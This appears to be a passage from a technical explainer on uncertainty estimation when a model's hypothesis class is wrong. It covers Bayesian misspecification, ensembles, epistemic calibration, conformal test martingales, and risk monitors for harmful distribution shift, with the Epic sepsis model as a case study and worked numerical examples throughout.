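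The epistemic estimate thus measures disagreement among the members of a class, and they can all agree on a wrong answer. Authors differ about what to call the uncertainty it leaves out. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts the misfit of the best available member as a "systematic" kind of epistemic uncertainty, because better assumptions would reduce it even though more data would not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) reserves "epistemic" for unknown quantities inside the chosen frame and uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about the frame itself. This narrower usage matches what posteriors and ensembles compute.

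### Growing certainty about the wrong member

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that if the truth lies outside the class, the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This happens because each observation shifts the odds between two members, on average in favour of the one with the smaller divergence. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x², with the noise known to be 0.1, the best line has a divergence of about 0.28 per observation. A line 0.01 higher everywhere has a divergence larger by 0.01²/(2 × 0.01) = 0.005. After 10,000 observations, the expected log odds between the two lines are 50, so the agent is almost certain that the higher line is wrong. The same data favour the true curve over the best line by log odds of about 2,800, but the agent never makes that comparison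 because the curve is not in the class.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that this result needs more than the usual assumption that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the closest member. There may also be more than one closest member. Suppose a coin is fair, but the class contains only coins that land heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4. If the agent starts with equal odds, its odds in favour of the 3/4 coin become 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 flips this difference is typically around 100 either way, so the agent is almost certain of one wrong coin, and which one depends on chance.

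In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) show the same effect by fitting a line to noisy data from a sine curve. As they increased the data from 15 points to 50 and then 250, the band of plausible lines narrowed around a line that plainly did not follow the curve.

In the running example, a learner that also estimates the noise level s from n points has an epistemic standard deviation of about

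(s/√n) × √(1 + 12(x − 1/2)²).

The term 12(x − 1/2)² is the distance score from the novelty detector, so this uncertainty grows as inputs become less familiar. But it also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data it becomes small at any fixed distance. The table gives the values for 10,000 points, along with those for a learner whose class includes the quadratics.

| Learner | Input | Epistemic standard deviation | Typical error | Error as a multiple |
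|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | x = 0 | 0.0025 | 0.167 | 67 |
| Lines | x = 2 | 0.0066 | 2.17 | 330 |
| Quadratics | x = 0 | 0.0030 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Quadratics | x = 2 | 0.030 | 0.03 | 1 |

At both inputs, the learner with the wrong class is less uncertain than the learner with the right one, because a line has fewer parameters to estimate. An agent that asked for help whenever its epistemic standard deviation exceeded 0.01 would do so at x = 2 if it had learned the correct quadratic, but not if it had learned the line. More data makes the line more overconfident, and its error at x = 0 is about 7 standard deviations with 100 points and about 670 with a million.

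Statisticians have corrections for posteriors under misspecification, but they mostly address a different quantity. Jewson describes the sandwich covariance, which gives how much the best fit actually varies between samples when the class is wrong. For the line at x = 0, it raises the standard deviation only from 0.0025 to 0.0027. It measures how precisely the data locate the best line and does not include that line's distance from the curve. Another correction raises the likelihood to a power w below 1, so that each observation counts for less. To make the standard deviation at x = 0 as large as the error, w would have to be about 1/4,500, which would make 10,000 observations count as about two. The same setting would make a learner with the right class needlessly unsure.

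### Misfit counted as noise

The line's misfit does appear in the agent's uncertainty, but the learner counts it as noise. It estimates the noise at about 0.125 instead of 0.100 because it cannot tell scatter around the curve from the gap between the curve and its line. A learner with a larger hypothesis class could predict better, and perhaps the mentor could too, but an agent that treats this estimate as aleatoric uncertainty will conclude that nobody could.

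If the designer fixes the noise level in advance, the misfit doesn't show up in the agent's uncertainty. White and colleagues give the formula for the posterior covariance of a linear model with known normal noise and a normal prior. It contains the inputs, the noise level and the prior, but not the outcomes, so the covariance is the same whether the data follow a line or a curve. When they made the true relation more curved, the fitted line moved but the standard method's uncertainty hardly changed. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a work on wind power forecasting, therefore adds a third term for misfit to the usual two. It notes that predictions can be unreliable even when epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are perfectly separated and neither is large.

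*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) finds a similar effect in generative models that produce random outputs for a given condition. If such a model underfits, its outputs vary too much, and under the paper's assumptions the extra variance is on average at least as large as the squared bias. This offers some protection because it makes the model's predictions suitably vague, but only on average over the training distribution. At x = 2, the line's total standard deviation is still about 0.125, and its error is 17 times that.

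How much this matters for modern networks is disputed. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that an ensemble of linear models would count approximation error as noise on a strongly nonlinear problem, but stresses that the inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper revised in 2026 whose subtitle calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", reply in effect that expressiveness removes only part of the bias. They start from the decomposition

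expected loss = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the aleatoric part. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all the datasets and training runs that might have occurred. Variance is the spread of individual predictions around that average. For the line at x = 0, with squared error and 10,000 points, noise contributes about 0.01 to the error, bias about 0.028 and variance about 0.000007. Standard epistemic estimates are designed to measure the variance, which here is less than 0.03% of the error that a better learner could remove.

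Jiménez and colleagues then divide the bias into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best member of the class, so it is zero unless the class is wrong. Estimation bias is the gap between that best member and what the learner finds on average. It comes from limited data and from regularization, meaning penalties and other devices that steer training towards simpler functions. They argue that approximation error vanishes for networks that can approximate any function, but that estimation bias remains because learning from finite data requires some regularization.

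To show the effect, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with a standard deviation of x². For x between 0 and 0.4, the noise is slight but the curve goes through more than seven full cycles. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. A faithful estimate would show high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right. They trained an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance. On the left, regularization kept the networks from following the curve, so the ensemble estimated substantial noise where there was almost none, while its epistemic uncertainty stayed low. They saw the same pattern on a real dataset, and estimation bias also inflated the aleatoric estimates of other methods.

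This experiment only partly answers the optimistic view in *JUCAL*, because a network that had fitted the curve would not have shown the problem. But it shows that a flexible class is not enough. It also complicates the diagnosis, because a wrong class and an underfitted right class both produce inflated noise with little disagreement. More data or weaker regularization can fix only the underfitting.

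### What the members of an ensemble disagree about

Ensembles have a further limitation that does not depend on bias. Least squares has a single solution, so ten straight lines trained to convergence on the same data from different starting points will agree everywhere, including at x = 2. Neural networks have many solutions and so do disagree, but their disagreement depends as much on how they were trained as on the evidence.

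*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for two idealized kinds of training. If the training objective determines the predictor, disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. If the objective does not determine the predictor, as when networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its scale depends on an optimizer setting. Practical training lies between the two.

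Jiménez and colleagues measured the shortfall by simulation. They drew 20 datasets from the same process, trained ten networks on each, and compared the spread of all 200 predictions with the epistemic estimate of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble captured the variation between training runs but missed the variation between datasets. Ensembles whose members were each trained on a resampled version of the data also underestimated the total, although resampling ought to help. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, randomness in training appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles often work well. The two findings are compatible, since an estimate can capture most of the variance and still fall short. Neither finding means that disagreement between ensemble members measures bias.

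Disagreement among ensemble members can also fail to rise when the inputs change. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that work on data arranged as nodes and links. Independently trained members converged to very similar functions and kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. Using an ensemble instead of a single network improved the score for probabilistic predictions by less than 3%. On one dataset, a different kind of model with much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the extra uncertainty would have been justified.

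Jiménez and colleagues recommend that users in safety-critical settings treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and assess bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Checking bias separately is sound advice, but the lower bound is less reliable for ensembles. If disagreement among an ensemble's members depends on an optimizer setting, changing that setting could increase the disagreement even when there is no more to learn.

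### What epistemic calibration guarantees

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) partly defends these methods. He accepts that bias cannot in general be inferred from a model's spread, but argues that a model can still be trusted "locally" if it is epistemically calibrated. He defines this for yes-or-no outcomes. For each input, the model produces a distribution Ψ of probabilities, one from each hypothesis. The model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same Ψ, the share of "yes" outcomes equals the mean of Ψ. Equivalently, the variance of Ψ equals the average squared distance between the hypotheses' probabilities and that share.

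The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which constrains only the mean, but a model with the wrong hypothesis class can still satisfy it. Suppose the chance of "yes" is 90% for half of the inputs and 10% for the other half, but every hypothesis in the class ignores the input and gives one fixed probability. With enough data, the posterior settles on 50% with almost no spread. All inputs then receive the same Ψ, and half of their outcomes are "yes", so the model is epistemically calibrated. Yet its epistemic uncertainty is practically zero, and every probability it gives is off by 40 percentage points.

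The gap arises because Hoarau averages over all inputs with the same output, while Jiménez and colleagues compare the prediction with the truth at each input. Hoarau points out this difference and presents his result as complementary. His condition guarantees reliability on average over inputs that the model treats alike. This guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs. If only inputs from the 90% half arrive, the share of "yes" outcomes rises to 90% and the calibration fails, although the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

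Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond the mean. So among predictions with a mean of 80%, those on which the hypotheses disagree widely are wrong just as often as those on which they all agree. The spread may still show where more data would help, but the better calibrated the model is, the less the spread can add to the mean as an error alarm.

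A failure of epistemic calibration can sometimes reveal a wrong hypothesis class. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression, which can represent only linear boundaries, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data for which a linear boundary was correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that he turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, it was the second worst calibrated of the methods that the definition suits. But the test compares predictions with outcomes, so an agent cannot run it using only its own uncertainty. It also requires grouping inputs by the joint output of all the hypotheses, and the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the size of the ensemble.

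### Posteriors that stay uncertain

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a learner whose uncertainty does not disappear when the class is wrong. An ordinary posterior can be described as the distribution Q over hypotheses that minimizes

−(1/n) Σ E_θ~Q[log p_θ(x_i)] + D_KL(Q ‖ prior)/n,

where x_i is the i-th observation. The first term scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores, so with enough data it pays to put all the weight on the best one. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimizes

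−(1/n) Σ log E_θ~Q[p_θ(x_i)] + D_KL(Q ‖ prior)/n.

The only change is that the learner now averages the hypotheses' predictions before taking the log score. It therefore keeps several hypotheses if their mixture predicts better than any one of them.

In the two-coin example, where the coin is fair and the candidates are 1/4 and 3/4, the new posterior tends towards equal weight on both, which gives the correct prediction of 1/2. This spread remains however many flips the agent sees, though it vanishes as usual if the class contains the truth. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method predicts better than the ordinary posterior whenever a mixture beats every single member.

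Persistent spread is therefore evidence that no single hypothesis suffices. For a standard model of success against distance, fitted to data on 5,988 golf putts, the ordinary posterior had one narrow peak, while the new posterior had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the professionals may fall into two groups of different skill. White and colleagues found that the uncertainty from a related method grew as the true relation became more curved. They also note that this method can differ from standard inference when data are finite, so the sign to look for is spread that stops shrinking as data accumulate, rather than a single wide posterior.

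The absence of spread is weaker evidence than its presence. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the candidates are still 1/4 and 3/4, no mixture predicts better than 3/4 alone. The posterior concentrates on 3/4, so the agent becomes certain of a wrong hypothesis. McLatchie and colleagues call this trivial misspecification, although the error it leaves need not be small. Their calibration guarantees also require some mixture of the hypotheses to match the true distribution exactly.

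The spread also doesn't indicate how wrong the predictions will be on new inputs. In the running example, suppose the noise is fixed at 0.1 and Q must be a normal distribution over lines. With unlimited data, the standard deviation settles at about 0.12 at x = 0, where the error is about 0.18. That is a large improvement on an ordinary posterior, whose standard deviation would go to zero. But at x = 2, the standard deviation is only about 0.35, while the error is about 2.2, because the score depends on accuracy only where there are data.

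Concept shift can also cause spread, even when the class is right. Suppose a learner with the quadratics in its class receives half of its data from y = x² and half, after a shift, from y = x² + 0.5. No single quadratic fits the pooled data, but an equal mixture of the two does, so the posterior keeps two peaks. The class contained the true function in both periods, and the spread came from pooling them. The theory assumes independent observations from one unchanging process, and nothing in the posterior shows whether that assumption failed. The method also takes a lot of computation. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple implementations are infeasible for high-dimensional problems, which for now rules out most large networks.

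An agent can instead treat doubt about its hypothesis class as a separate quantity. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, add a parameter ε to represent it. The agent judges each action by the worst case over all distributions within a divergence of ε from those its beliefs support. Under their conditions, the agent does not underestimate its risk in the long run if ε is at least the divergence between the true distribution and the best member of the class. For the line with known noise, an ε of 0.28 would be enough on inputs between 0 and 1, but it would have to be about 67 on inputs between 1 and 2. The agent cannot get either number from its posterior, because both depend on a true distribution outside the class.

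## What tests against observed outcomes detect

Outcomes can provide evidence of how far an agent's hypothesis class lies from the truth, which its posterior cannot show. In weather forecasting, the agent sees the outcome the next day, but in other settings it has to obtain the outcome, for example by asking the mentor. If it asks only about inputs it already finds doubtful, it learns little about the others.

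A monitor can compare the model's errors with the same model's earlier errors, or with the model's predictions about its errors, such as their typical size. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve makes the same errors this month as last month, so the first comparison raises no alarm. But near the ends of the line's range, its errors are larger than predicted, which the second comparison can detect.

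### Comparing errors with earlier errors

Conformal test martingales compare errors with earlier ones and need no assumptions about the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an observation fits the model. A common choice is the absolute residual, |y − prediction|.
2. When outcome number t arrives, compute its conformal p-value. This is the share of the t scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one.
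3. Multiply a running total M, which starts at 1, by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), where p is the new p-value and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

With λ = 1, the factor in step 3 is 2(1 − p). An unusually large error has a p-value near 0, so it almost doubles the total. A typical error leaves the total about the same, and an unusually small one shrinks it. The total behaves like the capital of a gambler betting that errors will be larger than before.

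The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. If it holds, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores so far, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, apart from rounding. They are also independent. The gambler then has no advantage, and by Ville's inequality the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

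A conformal test martingale cannot reveal a constant misfit, however many outcomes it processes. Suppose an agent uses the line fitted to y = x² and nothing changes. Its residuals near x = 0 are too large on the first day and just as large on the thousandth, so the ranks stay uniform and the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than it would be for a perfect model. The same is true of a model that predicts 1,000 for every input.

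The same property makes conformal prediction useful for building prediction intervals. An agent can choose a margin that covers 90% of the residuals on held-out data, with a small correction for sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, if the observations are exchangeable, the interval around the next prediction contains the outcome with at least 90% probability, however badly the model fits. A bad fit only makes the interval wider: with plenty of data, the margin is about 0.205 for the line and 0.164 for a learner that has found the curve. But the 90% is an average over inputs. The line's interval contains about 93% of outcomes for x between 0.1 and 0.9, but only 79% for x below 0.1 and 65% at x = 0.

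Some agents adjust the margin as outcomes arrive, widening it after every miss and narrowing it slightly after every hit. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse, the margin q changes by

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − 0.1),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is a step size. If the scores are bounded, the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data, including one whose distribution keeps changing. This protects the miss rate but makes it useless as a warning. If the line's inputs move from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2, the miss rate will return to about 10% while the margin grows from about 0.2 to about 1.9. An agent with self-adjusting intervals should therefore monitor their width.

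Vovk, Petej and colleagues (*Retrain or not retrain*, 2021) tested conformal test martingales on a dataset of wine quality ratings. They trained models on white wines, then supplied either more white wines or red ones. With white wines, the martingales lost capital, as they should when nothing changes. With red wines, their capital reached about 10^70 when the model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees).

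The speed of the alarm depended heavily on the choice of score. The martingale took a median of 70 red wines to reach 100 with the random forest's signed residual, and 222 with the absolute residual. The fastest score, the distance from each wine to the nearest one in the training data, took 29. It does not use the ratings, so, like the two-sample tests on inputs, it gives no evidence about whether the predictions were wrong.

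A comparison with past errors also weakens after a shift, because the past soon includes the new period. Suppose that 1,000 outcomes precede a shift and that every later error is larger than any earlier one. The tenth new error then has a p-value of at most 0.01. By the thousandth, the p-value can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and by the nine-thousandth, anywhere between 0 and 0.9. In some of Vovk and colleagues' runs, the martingale stopped growing once the red wines no longer looked unusual compared with the past data. If an agent resets its monitor and discards the older scores at that point, the large errors it has made since the shift become the new baseline.

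During a long period without change, the running total drifts towards zero and then needs many large errors to recover. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use a procedure called CUSUM, which compares the current total with its lowest earlier value. CUSUM can react quickly at any time, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits how soon false alarms come on average, but not the probability of ever having one.

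### Comparing errors with the model's claims

A calibration check compares outcomes with the probabilities or error sizes that a model predicts. The learner that fitted the line predicts residuals that average zero at every input, with a standard deviation of about 0.125. If that is correct, the mean residual of 100 outcomes with x below 0.1 has a standard error of 0.125/√100, or 0.0125, and should lie within two or three standard errors of zero. It is about 0.12, nearly ten standard errors away, so this check can detect on the first day a fault that the martingale never detects.

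The table gives the expected result for the lower half of the range, with 100 outcomes in each group. The upper half mirrors it.

| Inputs | Mean residual | In claimed standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.12 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.02 | −1.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.06 | −4.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.08 | −6.4 |

Testing ten groups at once requires a stricter limit than a single test does. A limit of 2.8 standard errors keeps the probability of any false alarm at about 5%. Even with this limit, about 15 outcomes with x below 0.1 would usually be enough to show that the line is wrong.

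The check works only because it tests different inputs separately. Over the whole range, the line's residuals average zero and have the claimed standard deviation. About 10% of them exceed 0.205 in size, almost exactly as a normal distribution with that standard deviation implies. An overall check therefore misses the misfit, which cancels out across the inputs, much as it did in the earlier example of a model that gave every input a probability of 50%.

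Ten groups are enough for one input, but dividing each of six inputs into ten ranges would make a million groups, most of them empty, so the designer has to choose which groups to test. The tests will miss a misfit whose errors cancel out within every chosen group.

A failed calibration check does not identify the fault by itself. The residuals also move away from zero if the relation changes to y = x² + 0.5, and a model from the right class can fail because it is underfitted. Running the check on randomly held-out data from the training period removes some of the ambiguity. A real failure on those data cannot come from a shift, because they have the same distribution as the training data.

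The same numbers can be used for either comparison. In one variant, Vovk and colleagues recorded, for each wine, the fraction of the random forest's 100 trees whose predictions were no higher than the actual rating. If the spread of the trees' predictions gave accurate probabilities, these fractions would be distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Testing them directly for evenness would be a calibration check. Vovk and colleagues instead ranked each fraction among the earlier ones, which removes any unevenness that was there from the start.

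### Shifts that leave the errors unchanged

A test on errors can also miss a very large change in the data. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs such a case from two normal variables X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 1/2. The forecaster knows that Y at a given x is normal with mean x/2 and variance 3/4, and scores each observation by its density under this distribution.

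In one simulation, the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2) after 10,000 observations, and the martingale rose above 10^255. In another, the means moved to (20, 10), far enough that the old and new points formed two separate clusters. Because the p-values stayed uniform, the martingale kept falling, and no other way of betting on them could have detected the change.

Only the smaller move changes P(Y|X). After the move to (2, 2), the mean of Y at a given x is 2 + (x − 2)/2, or x/2 + 1, so every prediction is too low by 1. After the move to (20, 10), the mean is 10 + (x − 20)/2, which is still x/2. This larger move is a pure covariate shift, so the forecaster's predictions remain exactly right. Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the forecaster's intervals also stay valid and get no wider.

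This insensitivity to new inputs often helps a deferring agent, because a novelty detector would send them all to the mentor and make the agent defer too much. But the forecaster in this example knows the correct relation, so she can rely on it 20 standard deviations from anything she has seen, and few real models come close to this.

Suppose instead that her hypothesis class contains only lines with slope 0.6. The best of these is y = 0.6x. Before the shift, its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.872, against 0.866 for the correct line, so the misfit is hard to notice. After the move to (20, 10), the line predicts 12 on average while the outcomes average 10. The residuals now average −2, more than two standard deviations from zero, and the martingale will grow quickly. The alarm needed both the misfit and the shift, because the misfit was constant and the shift left the relation between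 x and y unchanged.

The same thing happens to the line fitted to the curve when its inputs move from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2. If M is 1 when the inputs move, and 1,000 earlier scores are available, M will reach 100 after about seven new outcomes.

| Situation | Hypothesis class | Errors against earlier errors | Errors against claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Lines | no alarm | alarm near 0, 1/2 and 1 |
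| Nothing changes | Quadratics | no alarm | no alarm |
| Inputs move to 1–2 | Lines | alarm | alarm |
| Inputs move to 1–2 | Quadratics | no alarm | no alarm |
| Relation becomes x² + 0.5 | Either | alarm | alarm |

When inputs move, tests against outcomes raise an alarm about errors only for the learner with the wrong class, so they can reveal a wrong class where tests on inputs could not. They don't show whether the line's errors rose because its inputs moved or because the relation changed, so the agent needs further tests.

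Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining the forecaster's score with a Mahalanobis distance, which does detect the move to (20, 10). For diagnosis, it is better to run two separate martingales, one on distances and one on residuals, because a combined score cannot show which part caused the alarm. An alarm from the distances alone suggests that the old relation still holds on the new inputs. With two martingales, each has to reach 200 instead of 100 to keep the total probability of a false alarm at 1%.

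Changes that a martingale cannot detect can still be harmful. Suppose a model predicts accurately for one half of patients and poorly for the other, and then its accuracy on the two halves swaps. The absolute residuals have the same overall distribution as before, so a martingale that uses them does not grow. But the agent now trusts its predictions for the wrong patients. Uniform p-values guarantee the right miss rate only on average over all inputs.

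### Monitors that ignore harmless changes

A conformal test martingale can also raise an alarm when a model's errors get smaller. The martingale that Vovk and colleagues used sometimes bets on small p-values and sometimes on large ones. If inputs concentrate near 0.21 and 0.79, where the line crosses the curve, the typical error falls from about 0.125 to 0.1. Given enough data, the martingale will react to this drop.

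Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore proposed monitoring the risk, which is the model's expected loss. The user chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε. The method computes an upper confidence bound U for the risk on held-out data from the training period. As outcomes arrive, it also computes a lower bound L_t for the average risk since deployment, and it raises an alarm when

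L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary 90% bound after every new observation, and the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Their own bound keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on corrupted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest of the corruptions to a person. In a second experiment, a classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set left out the correct one. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the densest was consistently harmful.

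*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of outcomes that such a monitor needs. A second model supplies artificial labels for most of the inputs. The method averages the loss computed with these labels, then adds the average difference between true and artificial loss on the few inputs with real labels. This correction makes the estimate unbiased, however poor the artificial labels are. Good artificial labels mainly reduce the estimate's variance, so an alarm can come sooner.

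In an image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each step supplied one real label and 15 unlabelled images, and noise in the images gradually increased. The average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the real labels raised one at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that received harder questions from step 200. Its average risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. An agent that relied on either monitor to decide when to defer would have answered the harder questions alone for some 300 steps.

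Part of that delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose an agent's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average stays under the limit for another 333 steps, even if the monitor has the exact error rates. Zhang and colleagues deliberately target persistent degradation, and they point to other methods that test the current risk. Those methods would be more useful for an agent that can do irreversible damage.

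In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) monitor a deployed model without observing outcomes. Using labelled data from before deployment, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors and choose a threshold above which a predicted error counts as high. The monitor then tracks how many new inputs have a predicted error above the threshold. The second models explained only 10–26% of the variance in the errors, but they could often separate large errors from small ones. Over several thousand artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the mean predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the main method detected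 only 48% of harmful shifts, but fewer than 2% of its alarms were false.

In the running example, a model of the line's errors would learn that they are largest near 0 and 1, so it would raise an alarm if inputs concentrated between 0.9 and 1. If the learner had found the curve, it would err equally everywhere, and the same shift would raise no alarm. An ordinary two-sample test is less useful because it would raise an alarm in both cases. But like any monitor that uses only inputs, the error model cannot detect a pure concept shift. Its false alarm guarantee also assumes that inputs whose errors are small but predicted to be large do not become more common after deployment.

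All three methods use the model's initial risk as the baseline, which may already include error from a wrong hypothesis class. If a prediction counts as wrong when it misses by more than 0.205, the line is wrong about 10% of the time, while a learner that has found the curve is wrong only 4% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a monitor for the line should not raise an alarm until the error rate exceeds 15%. The 6 points caused by the wrong class are part of the baseline, so they don't trigger an alarm, even though the line is wrong 35% of the time at x = 0. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an acceptable baseline, which they define as conditions in which the model is known to perform satisfactorily.

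Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a partial remedy. A monitor can warn when accuracy falls below a fixed limit, such as 80%, rather than when it falls 5% below the accuracy in training. For a deferring agent, a natural limit would be the mentor's error rate. If the mentor were wrong 8% of the time, a monitor with that limit would eventually raise an alarm about the line even without any shift. The agent would learn from the alarm that it should defer more, but not what caused the errors.

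### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The difference between a change and a constant weakness matters in hospitals too. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, estimates which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, nurses had reported too many alerts, and the pause came three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalization.

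The study names dataset shift as a possible cause, since the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, but does not claim to have established this. It adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have been justified. The later review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* is less cautious and presents what appears to be the same episode as a clear case of a system that could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

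The model also performed poorly in other evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the original version found AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models performed worse and less consistently in practice than in the company's own figures. If a monitor had used the model's initial performance as its baseline at a site where the model did poorly, it would not have flagged the problem.

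Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The largest comparison of the two versions in these sources, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old version ran silently alongside the new one, so both scored the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, which suggests that its weakness was not confined to the first wave of the pandemic. The new version's AUROC was higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the encounters that triggered an alert involved sepsis.

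The improvement could suggest that the original hypothesis class was wrong. The old version was a penalized logistic regression, which combines its inputs in a weighted sum, while the new one uses an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent more complicated relations. But Epic changed several other things at the same time. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the old version had static coefficients, whereas the new one trains on each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that using antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the old version's poor results.

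Any of these changes could explain the better results. A distribution shift between the hospitals that supplied the old version's training data and those that used it could also explain its weakness. The record therefore does not establish that a wrong hypothesis class caused the poor performance or the surge of alerts in 2020. To test that explanation, researchers would have to fit both kinds of model to the same hospital's data, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis.

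## Finding which part of the data changed

If an agent's errors have risen and chance does not explain it, something has changed since the reference period. The inputs or outcomes may occur at different frequencies, the relation between them may have changed, or the agent's records of the inputs may have become faulty. The records are worth checking first, because a recording fault can look like any of the other changes and correcting the model will not repair it.

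### Faults in the data pipeline

A deployed model receives its inputs from a data pipeline, the software that computes them from databases, sensors and event logs. X is an input's true value, and X* is the value the pipeline records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, based partly on how much each one listens. If recorded listening (X*) falls, subscribers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the join, the step that matches subscribers to their listening records, may have failed and written zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

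Suppose that 10% of subscribers are inactive, and that 60% of inactive subscribers and 5% of active ones leave, so 10.5% leave overall. If a failed join then records zero activity for a random half of all subscribers, the share recorded as inactive rises to 55%. The recorded activity would look the same if 55% really had stopped listening. But the share who leave would rise to about 35% after a real loss of interest, whereas it stays at 10.5% after the failed join.

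The failed join also looks like a concept shift. Only 15% of the subscribers recorded as inactive now leave, down from 60%, because most of them are active people with missing records. P(Y|X*) has changed, although P(Y|X) has not. An agent that relearned from these data would conclude that inactivity is a weak warning sign, and would underestimate how many inactive subscribers leave once an engineer repaired the join.

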